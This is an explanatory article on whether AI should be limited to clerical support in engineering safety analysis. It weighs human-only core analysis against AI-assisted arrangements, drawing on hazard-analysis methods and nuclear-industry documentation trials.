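# Restricting AI to auxiliary roles in safety analysis: human-only core analysis compared with AI-assisted analysis

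## What does it mean to restrict AI to auxiliary roles in safety analysis?

Restricting AI to auxiliary roles in safety analysis means giving it the clerical work and leaving all reasoning about hazards and risk to people. Safety analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, with a judgement of how serious and how likely each one is and what the system's makers must do about it. Engineers analyse reactors, aircraft, cars, medical devices and robots, usually before they may be used. The clerical work includes filling in tables with hundreds of rows, keeping documents consistent with one another, and finding the clause of a standard that applies. Researchers have tried large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in answer to a prompt, on both the clerical work and the reasoning. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli,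 Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate subject, whether AI built into a product, such as the software a robot uses to recognise a person, is itself safe.

### From a description to a safety case

A care robot might help an elderly person out of bed by rolling to the bedside, offering two handles and lifting as the person rises. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the analysis of a similar real robot, MIRAS, a walking frame with a moving handlebar that helps patients in elderly care centres stand up from a seat, walk and sit down again.

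Before analysts can say how the care robot might hurt somebody, they have to describe the robot and the place where it will work, including the height of the bed, the frailty of the person and whether a nurse is within call. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise how engineers of critical systems such as flight controls work. These engineers start from the environment because that is where the hazards lie.

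The next step is to search for hazards. VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines a hazard as a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For example, a person being half out of bed with nothing supporting their weight is a hazard, and a broken hip is the loss that could follow. Guiochet notes that "hazard" can refer to a cause or a consequence, so someone experienced has to decide at what level to describe each one.

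For each hazard, the analysts trace the causes (a weak battery, a badly placed robot, a person who lets go), rate the risk and choose mitigations. They rate a risk by its severity and, where the data allow, its likelihood. Mitigations can create new hazards. For example, an alarm that summons staff after a fall may go off so often that they ignore it, and the hazard list for MIRAS includes frequent false alarms. The analysts therefore repeat the process until their new measures stop creating new hazards.

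The developers gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. They also report that critics say it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness, and that it risks becoming a paper exercise. People who did not build the system examine the case, and a regulator or certification body decides whether the system may go into service.

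Some of these steps are more prone to failure than others. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They place the failures earlier, in establishing whether those requirements covered the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, fatal mistakes mostly come from hazards that analysts overlooked or underrated, and the restriction reserves the work of identifying and assessing hazards for people.

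### Four ways of searching for hazards

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews experiments with LLMs that draw on four established methods, each of which has the analyst examine the robot in a different way.

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the process industries, a team combines each parameter of a design with guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" or "late", and works out the causes and consequences of each deviation. In a chemical plant, combining "flow" with "reverse" describes product running backwards through a pipe. For the care robot, combining the condition "the robot is in front of the person" with "no" describes a case where the person tries to stand while the robot is out of place, strains and falls.

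FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) starts with the parts. The team lists the ways each component or process step can fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The three scores are multiplied to give the failure's risk priority number. If the motor of the care robot's handlebar can jam with the person half upright, a team might score that failure 8, 3 and 4, for a risk priority number of 96.

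Analysts who build a fault tree start instead from an accident. They write it at the top and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it, until they reach basic events such as a pump that fails to start. For example, "person falls while the robot is lifting" might require both that the handlebar drops and that the person has no other support. The handlebar might drop because the battery gives out or because the software releases a brake.

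STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their *STPA Handbook*, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts take each command in the system and consider when it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. The care robot's command to lift is unsafe if it comes before the person has gripped the handles, even though no part has broken. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) accordingly includes human confusion, flawed assumptions and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can identify.

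This work takes patience. For MIRAS, one analyst considered 317 deviations from the conditions of use and 676 deviations from the messages that pass between patient and robot. Fewer than a third led to anything worth interpreting, and the final list had 16 hazards.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can check a hazard analysis by running it against a set of tests, as a programmer can with a program, and Siddique argues that better measurement would not change this.

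One obstacle is that the right answer depends on the setting. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is correctly rated low severity in a supervised industrial cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic whose patients cannot easily get out of the way, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not understand a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that American aviation law also takes the setting into account. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

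No one can verify before use that the list of hazards is complete. In the MIRAS project, a safety analyst and robotics experts held a workshop to identify hazards. They found 6 of the 16 that were on the list after a HAZOP adapted to diagrams of the robot's behaviour. They missed, for example, that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which seems obvious in hindsight. Guiochet does not claim that 16 is the true number, and says that no single technique finds every hazard.

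A hospital study gives a harsher example. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams of clinicians analyse the use of two antibiotics, and compared the results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of kinds that the teams had not listed, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The number of incidents is small, and reporting is patchy in any hospital. Still, the case shows that an analysis can be partly checked against incident records or a second method applied to the same system, although such checks can only prove it incomplete.

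Competent experts also differ. Siddique writes, without giving data, that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven expert teams' risk estimates for one ammonia storage plant. Their estimates for the rupture of one ten-inch pipe ranged from about once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, allowed differently for the hours when it stood idle, and taken failure rates from different sources. Medical staff also differed in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study at a British radiotherapy centre. Their individual scores for 17 of 34 failure modes varied by more than 5 on a ten-point scale before they settled the scores in a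 meeting.

All seven teams at the ammonia plant still identified the most important hazardous events, and those that worked with probabilities nearly agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. Common rules reduce disagreement further. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found results largely within one order of magnitude, with larger differences where no established method existed. So some of the disagreement that Siddique treats as inherent in safety judgement arises because analysts choose their own methods and data. But teams that follow the same handbook will also share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

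It is hard to measure how good AI is at safety analysis because there is no definitive list of hazards to check its answers against. Researchers can only score an LLM against a list that people drew up. If the LLM produces a hazard that is not on the list, it may be nonsense, or it may be one the experts overlooked.

### Core analysis and auxiliary tasks

Core analysis is the part of safety analysis that determines its content: identifying hazards, tracing causes, rating risk, choosing mitigations and accepting the remaining risk. Auxiliary tasks are supporting work that should leave this content unchanged, such as formatting, retrieval, cross-referencing and filling in templates. For the care robot, judging that a weak battery could make it drop a patient is core analysis. Copying that judgement into the manufacturer's template, numbering it and linking it to the matching recommendation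 are auxiliary tasks.

Siddique distinguishes core tasks from auxiliary tasks by the competence they require. Core tasks require knowledge of the technical domain, experience of how systems fail in operation, an understanding of the setting, and judgement, while auxiliary tasks mainly require familiarity with standards.

The division between auxiliary work and core analysis is older than LLMs. Guiochet's group built a prototype tool that generated empty HAZOP tables from diagrams of the robot, and compiled the lists of hazards and recommendations as the analyst filled in the rows. The analyst decided what to write in them. The tool was unfinished during the projects, so the analysts checked their tables against the diagrams by hand, which Guiochet names as a limitation. An LLM can do much less structured clerical work than such a tool because it accepts ordinary prose, but it can also change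 the meaning of the text it edits. If it shortens "the patient falls back onto the seat" to "the patient sits down", the table no longer records the hazard. This is a boundary error, in which a task classed as auxiliary changes the safety content. The boundary between auxiliary and core tasks is harder to draw than these examples suggest.

Safety analysis can find hazards only if someone has time to do it, so it is easy to understand why people want help. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial of FMEA in children's hospital care, staff proposed 19 topics for analysis, but 7 of the analyses were not carried out because the participants had no time.

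### Four arrangements

Humans and AI can divide the work in several ways, and the most important difference is what each sees and when. Siddique distinguishes four arrangements and gives a formula for the share of safety issues each should catch.

Under auxiliary-only use, which Siddique calls tool augmentation, people do all the core analysis and AI does only supporting tasks. The analysts work out by themselves how the care robot could injure someone, and the LLM then formats their tables and looks up clauses in the standards. The AI never makes suggestions about hazards, so the analysts can't be misled by them or benefit from them.

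In AI-first review, AI drafts the analysis and people then check it. The analysts receive a finished table of hazards for the care robot before they have thought about the question themselves, then correct it and add to it. Siddique calls this serial dependency and considers it the dominant pattern in practice, though he offers no survey to show it.

In an independent parallel analysis, people and AI both work from the description of the robot, and neither has access to the other's results until both have finished. A lead analyst then merges the lists, removes duplicates and settles conflicts. This requires a full human analysis plus the work of merging.

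In human-first analysis with AI challenge, the analysts also begin by completing a full analysis themselves. They then give it to the LLM and ask what they missed. The LLM might suggest, for example, that the person may be wearing socks on a polished floor, and the analysts decide whether to add that. The AI doesn't influence the analysts' own search, but its answer may rely on how they divided up the problem.

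Restricting AI to auxiliary roles means that analysts can use it for supporting tasks, such as formatting and cross-references, but do the core analysis themselves. The alternatives include reviewing an analysis drafted by AI and asking AI for gaps after people have done their own analysis. The fear that an AI draft will narrow analysts' thinking is a reason to reject the first alternative, but rejecting the second requires a further argument. Likewise, the belief that LLMs find hazards that people miss is a reason to want their suggestions, but not yet a reason to want them first. Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity rather than for the whole project, so the makers of the care robot could search for hazards on their own, ask an LLM for gaps, and still limit it to formatting and cross-references when they rate the risks.

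## Where does the line between core and auxiliary work run?

Choosing an arrangement for each activity requires knowing which activities belong to the core analysis. Siddique warns that a badly placed boundary lets safety content into the clerical work. Most of the tasks he lists as auxiliary, such as documentation and filling in templates, seem to combine clerical work with safety content when one follows an analysis of the care robot from start to finish.

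| Activity | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering documents | Disputed | Fetching the motor's data sheet is clerical. Choosing which past accidents to read affects which hazards the analysts think of. |
| Modelling the system | Core | If the model leaves out the night nurse, analysts are unlikely to look for hazards that involve the nurse. |
| Listing hazards | Core | The list determines what the rest of the analysis deals with. |
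| Tracing causes | Core | If nobody thinks of a worn brake, nobody will do anything about it. |
| Rating severity and likelihood | Core | The ratings decide which hazards get attention. Looking up the risk class that follows from them is auxiliary. |
| Choosing mitigations | Core | A measure can create new hazards, and the choice settles how much risk remains. |
| Checking against standards | Disputed | Finding a clause is clerical. Deciding whether it applies in a private home, and whether the design meets it, takes judgement. |
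| Tracing requirements | Disputed | Keeping existing links in order is clerical. Adding or deleting one can change which harms the records connect to a hazard. |
| Writing up | Disputed | Numbering and layout are clerical. Rewording a hazard can change it. |
| Updating after a design change | Disputed | Listing the changed parts is clerical. Working out which hazards a heavier battery affects is analysis. |

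None of the ten activities is entirely auxiliary, because the clerical tasks are parts of larger activities. A company that allows AI "for documentation" therefore still hasn't decided which tasks AI may do.

Every later step of the analysis depends on the modelling, even though modelling may look like mere drawing. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had LLMs produce FMEAs from diagrams, and report that poorly designed diagrams markedly affected the precision of the results. Bad diagrams also put people at a disadvantage. In the same paper, the LLMs could not reliably come up with new ways of detecting a failure, which is a practical reason to leave mitigations to people.

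Rating a hazard can involve both a core task, judgement, and an auxiliary one, table lookup. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others can avoid harm. A fixed table then converts the three ratings into an integrity level, which governs how strict the safety requirements must be. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLMs on hazard cases from industrial car projects. In one case, a car already slowing from 40 km/h approaches an intersection where a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that harm was fairly easy to avoid, which led to level B. An LLM gave the same severity and exposure ratings but judged the situation hard to control, which led to level D, the strictest. The lookup, which a spreadsheet could do,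 was correct both times, so the difference came entirely from the judgement of how much a driver can do in 33 metres.

Links between entries can express judgements too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes asking an LLM whether it recommends a link for each possible pair of entries. This could save engineers time and turn up links they had overlooked. In the paper's nuclear example, a release of radioactive material is linked to four losses, including death or injury, while a reactor shutdown is linked only to lost power generation. Without the link to death or injury, the analysis would show the release as a threat only to the environment and the plant's finances.

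Practitioners don't all draw the line where the table does. Florian Butsch of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, gave a talk titled *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* at a July industry meeting of the German network SafeTRANS (2026). The abstract describes an engineer-led workflow that "restricts the LLM's role". The LLM first helps to produce a system description, which people review, and then proposes hazards. A companion tool supports a first assessment of severity, exposure, probability and avoidability. All of these tasks are core analysis under the definition used here. In a limited manufacturing case, the workflow improved on an off-the-shelf LLM and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts alone. The workflow restricts the LLM through checkpoints and standard formats, so a buyer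 would be mistaken to read "restricts" as auxiliary-only use.

### Three criteria for an auxiliary task

Siddique's test, based on the competence a task requires, is hard to apply to small tasks because nearly all of them need a little judgement. Three conditions may be easier to apply: people can check the output against a fixed source, they would notice an error in it, and the task cannot add, remove or re-rate a hazard. Renumbering the rows of the care robot's hazard table meets all three. People can check the new table against the old one, a program that compares the two will show any altered word, and the row numbers don't affect safety as long as the references to them still match.

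Checking against a fixed source is good protection against invented content. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats LLM tools for hazard analysis as safety-relevant systems in their own right, and lists citing a standard that does not exist or does not apply among their familiar failures. The paper's own tool compares cited standards with a reference list. This should catch a standard that doesn't exist, but a list isn't enough to determine whether a robot that lifts frail people falls under the standard for personal care robots, the rules for medical devices, or both. Similarly, a checker can easily correct a wrong leak rate in a drafted reactor document by looking up the figure, but has nothing to look up if a paragraph is missing.

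Whether someone notices an error depends on who is reading. If an LLM changes a patient's fall to sitting down, the analyst who recorded the fall will probably object, but a colleague who inherits the file two years later has no reason to suspect a mistake. Restricting AI to auxiliary work makes such errors easier to catch, because the people who did the core analysis already know what the documents should contain. A company loses much of that advantage if it has someone else check the clerical output to save money.

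The requirement that a task be unable to change the hazards is the most important of the three and the most awkward to apply. Read strictly, it rules out almost any task in which an LLM can change the wording, since any edit could alter a hazard. If it applies only to the task's purpose, it rules out nothing, because tasks such as formatting a table are never meant to remove hazards. Software can enforce the strict reading for some tasks, for example by letting the LLM choose the layout while locking the text of each cell. Guiochet's older tool came close to this by generating empty tables for the analyst to fill. But locking the hazard list doesn't help when a task influences what people put on it, as a search for past accidents does.

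### How clerical work changes the analysis

Summaries can lose conditions that matter to the analysis. Suppose an analyst records that the handlebar may slip down "while the person is half upright and holding on with one hand", and an LLM shortens this to "while the person is standing up". The shorter version is true and easier to read, but designers can no longer learn from it that a weak grip on one side is part of the problem. Wu and colleagues found that LLMs describing driving hazards often left out road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and the surrounding traffic, all of which affect how likely a collision is and how a driver can respond. In their worked example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road colliding with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the LLM described a car on a straight road hitting "the vehicle ahead". The LLM clearly omitted the distance, which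 was in the material it received. The slope does not appear in the scenario as printed, so it would be unfair to count its absence against the model. These LLMs were writing new descriptions, so the result is only indirect evidence about how they summarise existing text.

A search can give analysts a skewed picture even when every document it returns is genuine and relevant. If they ask for accidents in which a lifting device dropped someone, they may get twenty relevant reports and miss the ones that staff filed under "patient found on floor". In the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues, a search of the incident reports could have shown the teams the omitted doses they overlooked, unless it ranked those reports too low for anyone to read. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) used STPA to study the use of LLMs, and identified risks in both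 how the tool behaves and how people interact with it. An incomplete search involves both, because the tool misses reports and this does most damage when the analysts assume they have seen everything.

Templates can introduce ratings that nobody made for the system being analysed. An LLM filling in the care robot's template might copy "severity: low" for an unexpected arm movement from an earlier factory product, although the same movement could be critical in a patient's home. The analyst then has to overturn a rating instead of making one, and may not realise there is a decision to make. Tetteh and colleagues' tool offers starter packs for cars, medicine, aviation and industry, which supply common losses, hazards and controllers (the people or devices that issue commands). The packs are sensibly intended to curb hallucination, the invention of false content. But the tool can also choose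 the pack itself from the system's description, and a care robot could plausibly count as medical or industrial. The choice of pack would then affect which hazards are listed before the analyst begins.

Removing duplicates can delete a hazard. "The robot lowers the handles before the person has sat down" differs by only one word from "the robot lowers the handles after the person has sat down", but the person may fall only in the first case. If a program merges the two and keeps the second, the table no longer includes the fall.

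No neutral setting prevents this. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) comes from a different field, but its method would work on any list of risks. A program turns each label into a list of numbers and merges two items if their similarity exceeds 0.85. According to the paper, a lower threshold risks merging distinct items, a higher one leaves near-duplicates, and the 0.85 threshold did not come from a formal sensitivity analysis. The program also merges items in chains, so if the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third, all three end up together, even if the first and third have little in common. Tetteh and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether items from different LLMs' analyses match, one based on shared words and the other on similarity of meaning. The word-based method's match rate was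 43 to 61 percentage points lower. Whether two hazards count as the same therefore depends heavily on the method, so someone who understands the hazards needs to approve each merger.

A completeness check can end up replacing the question it was meant to help answer. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, an LLM first proposes the system's controllers and their commands. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control, and the LLM must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This usefully prevents the LLM from overlooking a combination, but the slots cover only the controllers and commands it proposed. If it left out the night nurse, every slot can be filled even though the analysis contains nothing about a nurse and a patient giving the robot conflicting commands.

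The tool's results show that filling every slot guarantees little. Five LLMs analysed the same three systems, and the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183. More entries don't necessarily mean more real hazards, since a finely divided model produces more slots. Still, all five analyses were complete by the tool's structural standard. With one LLM, eight answers broke off partway, and the program recorded those slots as not applicable. A careful reader could find this in the program's records, but someone who only counted empty slots would miss it. Tetteh and colleagues recognise the danger, and their tool flags an analysis that is described as "complete".

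### Can a line exist if writing is part of reasoning?

These errors suggest that there is no clean line between core and auxiliary work, because people do part of their analysis by writing it up. An analyst who starts to write "the robot may drop the patient if the battery is weak" has to decide how weak, and may then realise that the low-battery alarm sounds only after the lift has begun, which is a new finding. If an LLM had written the sentence from notes, the analyst might never have asked how weak the battery had to be. Writing up therefore can't be classed as auxiliary as a whole.

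The objection is strong against letting AI write first drafts but much weaker against letting it handle page numbers, and most clerical work lies somewhere between the two. One reply is to ask what would happen if a task's output were wrong, rather than whether the task involves reasoning.

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) grade each use of an LLM by its autonomy, from assisting a person to acting without oversight, and by the impact of an error. Together these give four levels of risk. Documentation support and retrieval are typically minimal risk, summaries and consistency checks are low risk, and automated generation of requirements is medium risk. High-risk uses are highly autonomous and directly affect parts of the work such as control logic or verification results. Otten and colleagues say the framework still needs validation.

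They define their minimal class as tasks where errors have no impact on the system, and they would allow AI to be used "out of the box" for these tasks as long as a person checks that the output is plausible. Their example is retrieval. By their definition, a search that feeds a hazard analysis should not be in this class, and a plausibility check would not make it safe, because a search that omits the most relevant accidents will still look plausible. A busy reader may remember that retrieval is in the minimal class and forget that this holds only when errors cannot affect the system.

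They also assess a tool that checks requirements and suggests better wording. They rate its impact as medium because an error could affect later decisions, but its overall risk as low because an engineer approves every change and would detect deviations immediately. The low rating is reasonable for the changes the tool proposes, but it doesn't account for faulty requirements the tool fails to flag, which the engineer may now be less inclined to reread.

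Carsten Thomas of HTW Berlin and Michael Wagner of the company Edge Case add a criterion that helps with this problem. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper published in April by the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examine possible uses of LLMs across the engineering lifecycle of safety-critical systems. They classify the uses by impact, the LLM's autonomy, and the observability of the artifacts it generates, and in an extended version they call this the IAO taxonomy. They also compare the ways of reducing risk in each use with those that engineers already apply to traditional automation.

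For the care robot, reformatting a table and searching for past accidents can both be simple jobs done at an analyst's request, so autonomy alone would put them in the same category. Observability separates them because the analyst can compare the new table with the old one but cannot see the accident reports that the search missed.

Thomas and Wagner conclude that LLMs can bring substantial benefits as support tools but are a significant source of development risk without appropriate safeguards. They propose guidelines for responsible use and consider unwarranted rejection of these tools a risk alongside over-reliance. If a company draws the line so strictly that an LLM may not even renumber a table, its analysts lose time they could have spent looking for hazards.

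A line based on consequences doesn't refute the objection about writing, but it can be applied without settling where reasoning ends. However, someone has to estimate the consequences in advance, and nobody knows which dropped condition would have mattered until the analysis is finished. It is therefore prudent to assume that any change to the wording of a hazard, cause or rating could be serious, and to treat only layout, numbering and exact copying as harmless by default. That leaves fewer auxiliary tasks than Siddique's list suggests, so using AI for them will save less time.

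## How much time does AI save in auxiliary work, and how much does the restriction forgo?

AI can't save more time on auxiliary work than people spend on it, so the saving depends on how the hours in an analysis divide between auxiliary and core work. An invented example shows the calculation, and trials in the American nuclear industry give some idea of how realistic its numbers are.

### A 400-hour analysis

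Suppose the makers of the care robot spend 400 hours on their safety analysis, 160 on auxiliary work and 240 on core analysis. An LLM cuts the auxiliary work by 75%, to 40 hours, and people spend 20 hours checking its output. The total falls to 300 hours. Even if the auxiliary work and the checking took no time, the total would be 240 hours, because people would still do all the core analysis.

Suppose the company lifts the restriction and AI also cuts the core hours by 60%, from 240 to 96. With the 40 auxiliary hours and 20 hours of checking, the total is 156. A company that keeps the restriction forgoes a saving of 144 hours.

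That figure assumes that nobody spends extra time checking the hazards and ratings that AI proposes. Skipping this extra checking would be reckless, and each hour of it reduces the difference by an hour.

| Extra checking of core output | Total without the restriction | Hours the restriction forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 144 |
| 48 | 204 | 96 |
| 96 | 252 | 48 |
| 144 | 300 | 0 |

The advantage disappears if the extra checking takes 144 hours, 60% of the time people needed to do the core analysis themselves. Checking could plausibly take that long. A reviewer can quickly correct a rating that looks wrong, but to find out whether any hazards are missing, they have to search for them much as the original analysts would have done.

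How much time the restriction forgoes also depends on the alternative. Only AI-first review reduces the core hours, because independent parallel analysis and human-first analysis with AI challenge add work to a full human analysis. If the analysts need 15 hours to review an LLM's suggestions about what they missed, human-first analysis takes 315 hours, compared with 300 for auxiliary-only use. The restriction saves time compared with those two arrangements, so the argument for either of them has to be that it would find hazards the restriction misses.

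The split between 160 and 240 hours is a guess, and a stricter definition of auxiliary work would change it. If a company lets AI do only layout, numbering and exact copying, perhaps 60 hours still count as auxiliary. A 75% cut then saves 45 hours, but checking takes 8, so the total is 363 hours instead of 300.

### A reactor chapter drafted by AI

The 75% cut is a guess too. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, has published a trial that gives a lower figure. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI tool write one chapter of a preliminary safety document for DOME, a facility for testing small reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The trial used a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter describes the plant and site in general terms and summarises the safety case.

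The tool was an unfinished Microsoft product running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The laboratory had to use a government cloud that offered nothing newer than the GPT-4 series. For each part of the chapter, the tool retrieved passages from documents engineers had already written, including design descriptions, a hazard evaluation and an FMEA, and used them to write new text. The use was auxiliary by the description in Idaho National Laboratory's (2025) announcement of the collaboration, which said that the tool performs no analyses and only constructs documents for people to verify.

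The tool still changed the safety content. The design document limits leakage from the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The tool wrote 10,500, which no source document supports. Because of this boundary error, a reader who relied on the chapter would accept a containment that leaks almost twice as much as the design allows.

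Newer models did not make this mistake. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same prompt for the section on the plant's major structures to ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both gave the correct limit. On a five-point scale covering facts, technical meaning, completeness and citations, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5. ChatGPT got full marks for facts but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. A checker who only compared each figure with its source would miss this omission.

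Claude's perfect score also deserves some caution. In the description quoted in the case study, Claude wrote that the protection system acts on a vote of two out of four channels, but then listed only three channels. The voting rule is in curly brackets, so it may be a provisional value that Claude copied accurately from an unsettled design. Sinha Roy and colleagues don't mention the mismatch. Someone who knows reactors would want to ask about it, and that question is part of the core analysis even though it comes up while checking a draft.

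The test was small, covering only one section, and the three systems differed in more than their models. The Microsoft tool's retrieval settings also affected its text. When the relevance threshold was low, the tool added plausible features of nuclear plants that had no clear basis in this facility's documents. At the highest threshold, it left out the wind and snow loads that the structures must bear. An administrator could change such a setting without realising that it alters a safety document.

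Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter. They found it wordy and short of numbers, and complained that it did not clearly set out the safety classification of systems. The chapter gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, thirty times what the facility can host, and described emergency cooling and boric acid controls that belong to other kinds of reactor. The text also contained leftover instructions and remarks between the tool's AI agents. Some of these faults arose because the project team wrote the prompts without the analysts' help and the tool could not read tables or images in the source documents.

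The analysts nevertheless considered the chapter a usable first draft and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed the work, and there was no human-written chapter to compare it with because the approved safety document for DOME follows an older template. Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "expected" in their summary, but overstate it as "demonstrated" when they discuss next steps.

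A companion plan with the same title, by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), describes a better test. Experts who did not help write the approved document would compare it with the AI version, using a checklist that includes completion time. Government staff would then carry out a mock review. The published case study reports neither completion time nor a mock review.

In the 400-hour example, halving the auxiliary work, with editing included, would cut the total to 320 hours. Newer models may do better. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can perhaps take experts 70 to 90% of the way, and that they must examine the result because they remain responsible for it. The share of time saved could be smaller than that, because the remaining part may include the figures and omissions that take longest to find.

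### 208 pages in a day

In a second demonstration, which the US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March, an AI tool called Gordian, from the company Everstar, turned an existing preliminary safety analysis for the same generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page part of a licence application in one day. The department says a team of people typically needs four to six weeks. Gordian recast the analysis in the form required by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors.

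The department said that an expert checked the output for accuracy, omissions, consistency and grammar, and found that it had quality, rigour and depth. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that one subject-matter expert did the check and judged the text to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The department was a partner in the project and did not name the expert. It said that a benchmarking rubric and an AI agent for reviewing such documents were still to come.

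The comparison between a day and several weeks leaves out the time experts spent writing "skill modules", instructions for the tool on how to map one set of requirements onto the other, what each section needed and how to check its own work. Only part of that time should count toward this document, because later applications could reuse the modules. The single day also excludes the review and any corrections. At ten minutes a page, reviewing 208 pages would take about 35 hours, most of a working week.

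The four to six weeks given for a human team is a typical figure, and no team did the same job for comparison. The department doesn't say how many people are in such a team, or whether they produce a first version or a document ready to submit. So the demonstration makes a large saving in drafting time plausible, but doesn't establish its size.

Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For example, the care robot might normally lift at 5 centimetres per second and be unsafe above 12. If a converted document includes 12 in the normal range, it no longer shows the safety margin, even though every number in it is correct. The department also reports that the tool identified missing information in its sources, and Nuclear News mentions inconsistencies too. These findings could help the engineers even if nobody used the draft.

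The department's announcement also cites a recent study for the claim that AI could cut both document development and regulatory review by as much as 50%. The plan by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues makes the same claim about the potential of a method they had not yet tested.

### Searching records and sorting defect reports

Operators of existing plants use AI more modestly, mainly to find documents. Diablo Canyon in California was the first American nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which provided the supercomputer for training the search models. Communications of the ACM reported that the operator hoped to cut retrieval time from hours to seconds.

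The supplier, Atomic Canyon, has since worked with industry organisations to develop NIVA, an assistant for the whole US fleet, which it launched in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). By October nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI for use in their operations and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These numbers show demand for the help but don't measure the hours it saves.

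One part of NIVA searches operating experience, the industry's records of past events. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it matches meaning and context as well as keywords, and staff can then ask questions about the results. This could find reports that a keyword search would miss, but a plant that measures only how quickly it gets answers won't learn which reports the search missed.

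Plants also record defects in condition reports, which cover everything from broken office chairs to leaks. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, which describes MIRACLE, an Idaho tool for analysing such reports. Separating reports about furniture from reports about leaks is fairly clerical work. If the sorting also determines which leaks an engineer looks at first, the tool is rating risk, and a company that wants to restrict AI to auxiliary work would have to limit it to grouping the reports.

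### How slow analysis can harm safety

Forgoing the 144 hours seems to hurt the company, and it may also hurt the people the analysis should protect.

A hazard found late is harder to remove. If the care robot's analysts discover that the handlebar can jam after the company has ordered a thousand motors, managers may choose to add a warning label rather than change the motor. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The case supports early analysis, but it also shows that two people working part-time can do a useful one.

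Slow methods also discourage people from repeating an analysis. Suppose the robot gets a heavier battery, which changes its balance and stopping distance. If revisiting the affected hazards takes three weeks, someone will be tempted to declare the change minor. Mylius argues that a standard model of who controls what in a system reduces this effort, because analysts can see which commands a change affects. Such a model would help without AI, and AI linking tools limited to auxiliary work could make the process faster.

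The shortage of specialists is a harder problem. Better formatting would hardly have helped the hospital staff who had no time for some of their planned analyses. In an interview for Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's founder presents AI as a way to expand the nuclear workforce's capacity. The Idaho trial offers some support for this, since people who were not nuclear safety specialists produced the draft that the specialists thought would halve their work.

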